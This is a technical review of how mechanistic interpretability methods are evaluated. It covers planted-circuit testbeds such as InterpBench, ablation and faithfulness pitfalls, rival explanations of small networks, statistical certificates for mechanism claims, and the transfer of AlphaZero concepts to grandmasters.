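| | Values from other inputs | Averages | Zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task 93, swapping neighbours | 1.1% | 0% | 71.7% |
| Task 111, last element, then zeros | 5.0% | 15.6% | 77.2% |
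| Task 97, scaling by the maximum | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Small, choosing a name | 4.4% | 33.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-2 Small, later year | 1.7% | 1.7% | 55.6% |

On task 93 with zeros, 129 of the 180 pairs were misranked, and the favoured circuits agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often on average. All 30 rivals that had lost three quarters of the planted connections beat the planted circuit on faithfulness, even though they gave the network's answer about 11% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing.

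The headline figure is thus mostly a result about zero ablation. Mean ablation caused no misranking on the same pairs. This is expected if spare components supply constants that the rest of the network needs, since mean ablation preserves those constants and zero ablation deletes them. But no replacement is reliable in every case. When GPT-2 had to choose a name, mean ablation did far worse than zero ablation.

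Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison on circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and the connection version of subnetwork probing. With values from other inputs, the share of misranked pairs on InterpBench ranged from 2.5% for EAP-IG to 16.2% for subnetwork probing. The rates on the language models were mostly higher, but following the misleading score would have lost only one or two points of agreement there, and about a third of a point or less on InterpBench.

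### Restoring the missing signals

To test whether context distortion causes these errors, Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs of circuits and changed only the replacement signals, swapping some of them for the signals that the intact network produces on the same input. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals to swap. A selection counted as a repair only if it gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness on both the original inputs and fresh ones.

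They repaired 96 of the 100. In 60 cases, they only had to restore about 5% of the places that receive replacement signals, typically the inputs to a single component.

With so many attempts, some of the successes must be due to luck. At the 5% level, 72 pairs had a selection that worked on the first set of inputs, but for 12 of those pairs it failed on the second. Restored signals can also carry information that the circuit would never compute itself. Geng and colleagues therefore offer restoration as a diagnosis, not as a better score. The diagnosis is fairly convincing because the circuits did not change between the wrong ranking and the right one.

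### A behavioural yardstick in a mechanistic testbed

Here, a "worse" circuit is one that reproduces the network's answers less well, whether or not it is further from the planted circuit. Geng and colleagues judged the circuits by this task-level standard even though they had mechanism-level ground truth for ten of their networks.

They used this standard because it works equally well on language models, where nobody knows the true circuit, and because it allows for the possibility that several circuits are valid. It also tracks the planted circuits reasonably well. The planted circuits agree with their networks on 97% to 100% of answers, and agreement generally falls as edits replace more of the circuits' connections.

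The problem is clearest on task 111, where the correct output is the last element of the list followed by zeros. A circuit that always output zero would be right at about eight of nine positions. Rival circuits that had lost 75% of the planted connections still gave the same output as the network 90% of the time, so behaviour on this task hardly distinguishes the planted circuit from one with most of its connections missing.

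The two standards lead to opposite conclusions on task 2, reversing a list. The 30 circuits that EAP-IG found agree with the network almost always, while the planted circuit agrees only 97.8% of the time. When everything outside the circuit is replaced with zeros, the planted circuit has the higher faithfulness in all 30 comparisons. Geng and colleagues' definition counts all 30 as errors, even though the higher-scoring circuit is the one the testbed's builders put in the network. The same happened in every comparison on two other tasks. The three tasks together account for at least 85 of the 132 errors recorded for EAP-IG under zero ablation on InterpBench.

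The result for task 93 also holds under a different standard. The planted circuit agrees with the network on 99.9% of answers, so no other circuit can score more than about 0.1 points higher. An average loss of 61 points is therefore possible only if the planted circuit was the better one in most of the misranked pairs.

Geng and colleagues knew how many planted connections each edited circuit kept, so they could have run a mechanism-level version of the experiment on these circuits by measuring how often a circuit that kept fewer connections got the higher score. They acknowledge the limitation, saying that they show a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to identify the mechanism.

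### Whether forced circuits are enough

With values from other inputs, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs of discovered circuits on the language models and 8.7% on InterpBench. Geng and colleagues warn that the two sets differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to InterpBench's construction. Even so, testing only on InterpBench would have made faithfulness look more reliable than it was on the language models.

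In a forum discussion about standards of evidence in interpretability, one of InterpBench's developers defended the general approach. The developer argued that researchers could require methods to recover known answers from model organisms, which are networks built to have a particular property, instead of trying to anticipate every way an interpretation could be wrong. The organisms would still need to be made realistic enough, but the developer thought the field could improve them step by step with better execution than InterpBench's.

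The reply was that this work is valuable but doesn't replace ordinary scientific care. Researchers who train a network realistically don't know whether it learned the algorithm they had in mind, but if they force it to use that algorithm, the forcing or the algorithm itself may be unrealistic. Benchmarks of a model's abilities don't have this problem, so people can simply try to raise the score. Someone who did that on InterpBench might only get better at interpreting InterpBench's networks.

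The evidence so far favours the reply. EAP's trouble with small gradients and the constants that interfere with zero ablation both seem to result from forcing the network to follow a circuit, and each changed the conclusion about a method. But researchers found these problems because they had known circuits to check against, which is much the kind of iteration the first side had in mind.

### One task, six procedures

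Each InterpBench network has its own task, so a method could partly succeed by working out the task and guessing a sensible circuit for it. This doesn't work on Sun and Toneva's permutation detectors, because all 600 do the same task with procedures that the researchers chose.

Here is how four of the six procedures would check whether a list of four numbers contains each of 1 to 4 exactly once.

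| Procedure | 3, 1, 4, 2 (yes) | 3, 1, 3, 2 (no) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort, then check that neighbours differ equally | differences 1, 1, 1 | differences 1, 1, 0 |
| Sort downwards, add each position, check that the sums are equal | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Sort, then check that odd and even alternate | odd, even, odd, even | odd, even, odd, odd |
| Count the smaller numbers for each, check for repeated counts | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 1 |

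The fifth procedure also sorts, and the sixth begins by checking for equal elements. (The functions are not quite identical. As described, the procedure in the first row would accept a list of ten equal numbers, because all the differences are then zero.)

Sun and Toneva assembled the procedures from InterpBench's RASP programs, compiled them, and used strict interchange intervention training to make the variants. These range from 2 to 6 layers and from 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Two networks with the same procedure can therefore differ greatly in size, so a method can't succeed just by recognising an architecture.

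Their congruity score tests whether two networks share a procedure without working out what it is. It needs siblings, meaning other networks known to follow the same procedure as each of the two. It also needs a distance between networks, which here depends on how well a linear map can predict one network's activations from the other's. In each of n rounds there are two comparisons. Is network 1 at least as close to a sibling as it is to network 2? Is network 2 at least as close to a sibling as it is to network 1? If s is the total number of times the answer is yes, then

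congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the procedures are the same, the sibling and the other network are equally likely to be closer, so about half the answers are yes, s is close to n, and congruity is close to 1. If the procedures differ and the sibling is always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

The average of 0.01 between sorting and counting networks thus means that siblings won about 99.5% of the time. The average of 0.43 among the sorting networks corresponds to about 79%, so they resemble one another but are still distinguishable. It makes sense that they should, as they all begin by sorting. (If the 0.43 includes comparisons of each procedure with itself, which score near 1, the figure for different sorting procedures is only about 0.24.)

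The score can fail to separate two procedures whose networks are easy to tell apart. Suppose the networks for one procedure have almost identical activations, and the activations of networks for another are scattered widely around them. A network from the tight group is always closest to its sibling, but one from the scattered group is always closer to the tight group than to its own sibling. Then s equals n and congruity is 1. Sun and Toneva identify wide scatter within a procedure as a condition under which the comparison can fail.

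Sun and Toneva base the score on a definition of equivalence, in which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They measure how far apart the two sets of networks are, and prove that similar activations limit this distance. The limit is looser when an interpretation is vague, because it then fits a large and varied set of networks. Equivalence in this sense always depends on the level of detail in the description. Whoever generates the sibling networks sets that level by deciding which changes to a network leave its interpretation intact.

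Sun and Toneva also tried the score on language models given the task of choosing a name. Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Sun and Toneva made siblings by replacing the activations of attention heads outside the circuit. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but models in a family also share training data and much of their design, which alone could make their activations similar. The permutation detectors are better evidence, although Sun and Toneva trained all of those siblings to imitate the same compiled network, so they share a history too.

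Congruity measures whether two networks match but doesn't identify what either of them does. The same 600 networks could be used for a harder test, in which a method has to identify the procedure that a given network follows. Guessing would be right one time in six. A method with access only to the networks' answers should do little better, except where the networks' rare mistakes reveal the procedure.

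## Can a network's mechanism be pinned down?

Testing whether a method can identify one procedure out of six assumes that each network has only one right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked that assumption on networks small enough for an exhaustive search of candidate explanations, and found that a single network usually has many explanations that pass the standard tests.

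### Listing every explanation

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched the network in two ways.

First they listed every possible circuit, ran each one as a separate network, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, and most circuits allowed many. Suppose a unit outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. It is an OR gate if the cut-off is 0.5 and an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. A reading counts only if its gates fit together through the whole circuit. Even so, the 85 circuits had 45,543 readings in total, an average of 536 each.

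The second search started from two candidate algorithms for XOR. Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of units that carry an algorithm's variables with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. They found 159 such mappings, with some for each algorithm.

It may seem odd that one network can pass every swap for two algorithms, but a network simple enough to check by hand can do it. One formula for XOR is "a or b, but not both". Another is "a without b, or b without a". Let the first hidden layer compute

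r = max(a − b, 0), s = max(b − a, 0), t = max(a + b − 1, 0),

let the second compute u = r + s + t and v = t, and let the answer be 1 if u − v is above 0.5.

| a, b | r | s | t | u | v | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both formulas have an IIA of 1. In the second layer, u is "a or b" and v is "a and b", and swapping either one changes the answer as the first formula predicts. In the first layer, r is "a without b" and s is "b without a". The network adds t to u and then subtracts it, so the answer is 1 whenever r or s is 1, as the second formula predicts. For example, if r comes from the input (1, 0) and everything else from (1, 1), u is 2, v is 1 and the answer is 1.

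Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two formulas conflict by that definition, even though both are true of this network and each leaves out one of its layers. Some of the 159 mappings may be compatible in the same way, so the count probably overstates the number of real conflicts.

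The circuit counts are weaker evidence than the mappings, which had to pass intervention tests. A circuit only has to give the right answers on slightly noisy versions of four inputs, which is an easy task-level test.

The problem gets worse in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on many networks trained on various logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates, so training on more tasks may reduce the number of rival explanations. But a more realistic network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, still had 3,209 working circuits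 in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see no good reason to dismiss a quite different one because it needs one more unit. They think stricter criteria might help, such as requiring a justification for everything an explanation leaves out. Another option is to accept several explanations, as long as each can be used to predict and control what the network does.

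### When the mapping does the work

The number of algorithms that fit also depends on how complicated a translation researchers allow between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that does the task. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as all finite texts can.
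- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild assumptions for a language model. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

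The idea behind the theorem is that activations identify the input if they differ for every input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore contain a table of the values the algorithm would compute for each input. After a swap, the mapping can convert the new values into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. IIA is then perfect even if the network doesn't compute those values, because the mapping supplies them.

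This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks as flexible mappings to align a simple algorithm with Pythia language models on the task of choosing the right name. The IIA reached 100% even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the earlier task of comparing two pairs, a flexible mapping made every layer look about equally good, whereas with rotations, the earlier layers had looked better, so the extra flexibility removed evidence about where the variables are.

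The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that training will find it. For an algorithm that just copies the first input, IIA stayed near 50% under every kind of mapping, probably because even the flexible mappings were not powerful enough.

Researchers usually respond by restricting the mapping to a rotation, followed by a swap along a few directions. On the name task, such mappings came close to perfect IIA only when the model was fully trained. However, with this restriction, researchers will miss any variable that a network encodes in a more complicated way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no such variable was known in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do store sequences in clearly nonlinear form. Othello-GPT also seemed to use a nonlinear encoding until researchers changed the labels from colour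 to ownership.

Linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mapping can join two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that controls the output. Suppose a network stores the gender of a sentence's subject as g, which is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", but never uses it to choose the verb. A second number, n, controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Swapping activations along the diagonal between g and n, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, moves the state (g, n) from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the network outputs "are" instead of "is". Gender seems to control the verb, but only because the swap turned a difference in g into a change in n.

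They found a less contrived case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. They hypothesized that the model keeps a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable from the second sum to the first should change 91 to 81. A rotation alone could not produce this change, but adding a small linear map on two of the rotated coordinates did. However, when the researchers removed those two directions from the model, its accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random directions left it at 99.1%. This small drop is not conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the same method could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a carry would not do. Llama may still keep a carry in a form that these mappings do not find.

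### A program written in advance

A match is more impressive if researchers write down the program before they look inside the network. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, did this for adding 1 to a binary number. The program came from earlier theoretical work and uses B-RASP, a version of RASP in which every value is true or false. For a number with bits b₁ to bₙ, read from left to right, it computes three variables at each position k:

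B(k) = bₖ

C(k) = bₖ₊₁ AND bₖ₊₂ AND ... AND bₙ

Y(k) = B(k) XOR C(k)

B copies the bit, C is the carry, and Y is the new bit. A carry reaches position k only if every bit to its right is 1. The last position has no bits to its right, and C is 1 there by convention. This is the 1 being added. The steps for 1011 (eleven) are as follows.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, the old bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
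| C, the carry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y, the new bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 1100, or twelve.

Lu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to add 1 to half of all 16-bit numbers, and the networks learned to do the same for all the others. For each variable in the program, the researchers looked for a single direction along which swaps would change the output as the program predicts. Since each bit is 0 or 1, chance is about 0.5.

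| Variable | Best location | IIA | IIA, untrained network | IIA, network trained to subtract 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | first attention layer | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| C | first MLP | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Y | second MLP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The locations fit the program, which needs attention to copy a bit and MLPs to compute the logic. Lu and colleagues also tried two wrong programs, one with AND in place of the final XOR and one with OR. The IIA for Y fell to 0.52 and 0.54.

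This is good evidence that the network holds the old bit and the carry separately and uses both. A single rotated direction was not flexible enough to create a match in the untrained networks, unlike the mappings that worked on random Pythia models. The swaps were also a stricter test than probes. Linear probes could read every variable with at least 97% accuracy, but swaps along the probes' directions had an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82.

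The wrong programs are a weaker control than they look, because they don't add 1. With AND in the last step, 1011 becomes 0011 instead of 1100. A network that gives the right answers is very unlikely to match such a program, whatever procedure it follows. The network trained to subtract also computes a different function. Y is the answer, so its high IIA mostly shows that the answer is present before the final output.

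Testing the mechanism would require a rival program that always gives the right answer. One such program finds the rightmost 0, then flips it and every bit to its right. If there is no 0, it flips every bit. In 1011, the rightmost 0 is at position 2, so positions 2, 3 and 4 flip and the result is again 1100. The positions that flip are exactly those where C is 1, so a network that followed this program and marked the positions to flip could pass the same swaps for B, C and Y. The rival differs only in how it computes C. Detecting that difference would take a separate test for a variable that holds the position of the rightmost 0.

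So the match supports the three variables and their roles in the last step, but it leaves open how the network computes the carry.

### The price of a claim about mechanism

All these results come from a finite number of swaps. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the group that studied addition modulo 23) works out when a finite experiment can settle a claim about mechanism. They define a certificate as a rule for ending an experiment and asserting the claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it if it is false.

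The cost of a certificate depends on how hard it is to distinguish the actual mechanism, θ, from the nearest mechanism θ′ for which the claim is false. He and colleagues measure this with an information distance,

D\* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ · KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here a is a type of experiment, wₐ is the share of trials given to it, and Pₐ is the distribution of its results. KL divergence measures how different the results would be under the two mechanisms. D\* is therefore the information gained per trial when the experimenter divides the trials among the experiments in the best way.

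If D\* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. This is the case for someone who sees only the answers of the clock and pizza networks at modulus 59. He and colleagues construct a similar pair, a recurrent network and a feed-forward one, for a debate about theories of consciousness. Recording a single internal unit distinguishes those two networks with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

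If D\* is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed needs at least ln(1/α)/D\* trials on average. Suppose the claim is that some set of three units or fewer carries a variable in more than 90% of swaps, and the best set actually succeeds in 94%. The nearest false case is a set that succeeds in exactly 90%, so

D\* = 0.94 · ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 · ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102.

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, and the minimum is 293 swaps. The certificate that He and colleagues recommend took about 1,280 swaps, partly because it also had to find the right set among 42 candidates. If the best set succeeds in only 92% of swaps, the minimum rises to about 1,260, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of swaps needed.

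Researchers are often less careful, testing a circuit on a batch of prompts and reporting whether it passes. With 100 prompts, this approach accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

### Same accuracy, different sizes

He and colleagues used the 90% standard to compare 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each has six hidden units and learned to output whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 do this with 100% accuracy.

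To find the units that carry this information, the researchers swapped activations between the starts of two sequences and then continued with the same ending. Each network has only six units, so the researchers could test every set. The smallest set that passed had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They found the same kind of variation in six language models on the task of choosing a name. One is OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, and the other five share its architecture and were trained alike except for the random seed. All six are at least about 99% accurate. The table shows how often swaps succeed with the best set of attention heads, and how many heads a set needs to pass at each of two thresholds.

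| Model | Best two heads | Best three heads | Heads needed, 90% | Heads needed, 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The five seeds have circuits of the same size at the 90% threshold but not at 95%. Over the second half of one model's training, its circuit size at 95% went from two heads to three and back to two, while accuracy hardly changed. A difference of one head may only mean that a model spreads the same computation slightly more widely across its heads.

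The heads of the best pair are also in similar layers across the five seed models. One is always in layer 8, and the other is in layer 10 in four models and layer 9 in the fifth. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so these circuits may be more alike than a list of their heads suggests.

He and his colleagues then registered claims about seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and predicted how much testing each claim would need before testing it. They certified 220 of 223 claims. Certifying that a certain number of heads is enough usually took little testing, because one good set proves it. Certifying that no pair of heads is enough took more than 100,000 swaps, because every pair has to fail.

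A certificate of this kind shows that some set of heads carries the answer on a given type of prompt, but not what the heads compute or whether another set would also work. More trials wouldn't decide between the two formulas for XOR, because every weight of that network is already known and both formulas fit it. Ruling one out would require a stricter definition of an explanation.

### Differences that may be superficial

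Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, using five sets of tokens: four frequency bands, from rare to common, and a mixed control. They ran the search three times for each combination of model and token set, which gave 75 circuits.

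The circuits differed from band to band, and those for rare tokens were larger, but the models did not appear to copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. Connections found in only one band's circuit also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands did not spoil the result, and repeated searches within one band found different circuits. The paper calls the apparent difference phantom specialisation, and suggests that ACDC picks more or less arbitrarily among many circuits that work equally well.

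The tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits differed in both structure and function. But the negative result on Pythia covers only connections between whole components, so the models could still treat rare tokens differently inside a component.

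How researchers evaluate a circuit can hide all this. A circuit's accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points if they keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components instead of only those the search selected, so nearly any version of the circuit looks good.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what separately trained networks have in common. A core is a small set of directions in a network's activations that is necessary and sufficient for a task. In one experiment, three transformers learned to predict a random process with four states, where the next state depends only on the current one. Their weights were almost unrelated, but each had a core of three directions out of 64, and the activations in the three cores matched almost perfectly after a linear change of coordinates. The cores also reproduced the main numbers that describe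 how the process evolves.

The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but random sets of three directions in a 64-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so this is not a deep difference. Part of what the cores share may follow from the task, whatever steps a network takes to perform it. To predict this process, a network has to represent four probabilities that add up to 1, and these have three degrees of freedom.

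Schiffman's networks for addition modulo 53 all had cores that rotate when one input increases by 1, but their sets of frequencies differed. The clock and pizza algorithms would probably both produce such rotations, because both end with a point at the angle of the sum. A shared core can therefore show what all the solutions have in common without showing which one a network uses.

Similarity between circuits can also be an artefact. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in ordinary and sparse versions of a model that predicts steps in simple proofs. The circuits shared few connections but seemed to share many attention heads. Much of that overlap came from a fixed rule for choosing among heads with equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random.

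### What planting settles

Planting guarantees that at least one description of a network is true. If it also fixes where each variable is held, researchers don't need a flexible mapping to match the network to an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention doesn't necessarily show where each variable is. For networks trained on swaps, such as InterpBench's, the guarantee is limited by the quality of those swaps.

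Planting a mechanism in a network does not guarantee that its description is the only true one. Sun and Toneva note that more than one alignment can exist between the same network and algorithm. Suppose someone builds the XOR network above to compute "a or b, but not both" in its second layer, and a method finds "a without b, or b without a" in the first. A grader who only compares this finding with the planted answer would mark it wrong. It would be fairer to test the finding with the same swaps, at a level of detail chosen beforehand, and reject it only if it fails.

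Passing the swap tests isn't enough if the method can use any mapping, because it could find the planted algorithm in every network. Testbeds can reveal this problem if they include networks that do the same task by different procedures, such as the permutation detectors that sort and those that count. If a method finds counting equally well in both kinds, its result probably comes from the mapping rather than the networks.

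Even then, a network built to sort might also happen to contain the counts. In a very small network, researchers can search for them exhaustively. In a larger one, they can remove the activations that supposedly hold the counts and see whether the network still does the task, as Sutter and colleagues did with the carry in Llama.

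## Which claims need which ground truth

The ground truth a testbed needs depends on the claim people want to make. Many uses of extracted knowledge do not depend on a network having only one procedure. For example, people can forecast a model's decisions about used cars without knowing its circuits, but they need to know the circuits to be sure that the model has no hidden way of reaching those decisions.

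### What a microscope would have to deliver

Microscope AI would involve several kinds of claim. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes it as "a way of learning about the world without directly taking actions in it". In a comment on the post, Olah confirmed the account and credited Nick Cammarata with the name.

The full proposal also includes a safety check. While training the model, researchers use interpretability tools to confirm that it isn't performing optimisation, which here means searching for actions that achieve a goal. This check tests the claim that a certain kind of procedure is absent. Decisions based on the extracted knowledge depend on a different claim, that the knowledge is true.

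Olah imagined that researchers could eventually turn a network into faithful, readable code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. His teammate Gabriel Goh explained in a comment on the post that a faithful version could replace the original "with no impact on final accuracy". By itself this is a task-level standard, and the two programs for adding up the numbers from 1 to n would both pass it. But Goh expected to reach the readable version by rounding or removing the network's own weights, which would provide some evidence about the mechanism.

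### Six kinds of claim

| Claim | What the testbed must know | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The network holds information about X | The value of X for each input, and how well simpler methods predict it | The Othello board |
| This rule predicts its behaviour on inputs like those tested | Its answers on such inputs, and how well people can predict them without the tool | *Pando*'s rules for buying a car |
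| The rule also predicts its behaviour on new kinds of input | Its answers on the new inputs, which the method must not see | Sorting crowded lists |
| This is the procedure it uses | The variables, where they are held and what they affect, at a stated level of detail | Permutation detectors that sort or count |
| No other procedure is at work | What the rest of the network contributes | InterpBench's spare components |
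| What was extracted is true of the world | The facts themselves | Planted beliefs about baking cakes |

The claims do not build on one another, because an account of a network can be false and still contain true statements about the world, or be perfect and still contain false ones.

### Information in the activations

To check that a network holds information about X, researchers need labels for X, but they don't need to know the network's function or mechanism. For example, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could predict many human chess concepts from the activations of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and had never seen a human game.

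A claim that information is missing is harder to check. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

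That may be right, but colour probes on Othello-GPT also did poorly, even though the information was present under different labels. Showing that a method can detect a real absence would require networks whose builders have partial knowledge of the mechanism, meaning they know either how the concept is encoded or that it isn't there.

### What the grandmasters learned

In a later review of Hubinger's post, Daniel Filan wrote that Go players had learned a lot from the moves and win probabilities of strong programs, but he knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from examining the programs' internals. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to get new chess knowledge from a program's internals and tested the result on people.

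AlphaZero chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and compared it with worse ones from the same search. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. If z⁺ₜ is the activation vector at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the one in a worse line, v has to satisfy

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

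Among the directions v that satisfy the inequality, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, so that each concept would involve few units. As written, this rule would always choose v = 0, so the calculation presumably also requires some minimum difference. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

They looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions are likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training. They then applied two filters.

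The teachability filter used a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. The student was trained to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The novelty filter kept a concept only if its direction was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

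Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each first tried puzzles from three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles and tried new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
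| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains and two losses producing a net gain of 11 puzzles, it should be at least about 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so the improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than a standard error of 0.12 would imply.

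A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study therefore tested whether people who had seen some of AlphaZero's moves could predict its moves in other positions of the same kind. The ground truth for this is task-level, and researchers can easily obtain it by running AlphaZero on any position.

The result is little evidence of how AlphaZero chooses its moves, because a direction could group similar positions well even if the network never used it. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also describes a test that amplifies a concept in the activations to see whether the network uses it. Success on that test would be evidence that the concept affects play, but would not show the steps involved.

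It is also unclear how much the concepts contributed to the grandmasters' improvement. The student networks taught with a concept's positions improved more than a comparison group taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also did better on random positions, so some of the benefit was general. The grandmasters had no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the grandmasters to look for more counterintuitive moves.

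A black-box baseline would help here, as it did in *Pando*. Researchers could choose positions only because the two versions disagreed on them, without using activations, and have other players study AlphaZero's solutions. If those players improved as much, the improvement would be due to AlphaZero's moves rather than the concepts found inside it. The baseline can't reveal AlphaZero's mechanism, but testing this claim doesn't require knowing the mechanism.

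### Inputs that nobody has tried

The case for looking at mechanisms is stronger when people want to rely on a network in unfamiliar conditions. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this with a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". In their imaginary training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article "el". The neuron might respond to doctors or to men, and testing the model on sentences like those in training can't show which.

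A sentence about a female doctor can show whether a neuron responds to doctors or to men, because the neuron will be active only if it responds to doctors. Lee and colleagues conclude that an interpretation must also hold outside the training distribution before people use it to detect bias.

In this example, however, researchers could tell which interpretation is right by checking translations, without looking at the neuron. Because the neuron determines the article, the two interpretations predict different translations for sentences about female doctors. Inputs from outside the training distribution can replace knowledge of the mechanism if researchers know which inputs to try and the competing interpretations predict different answers on them.

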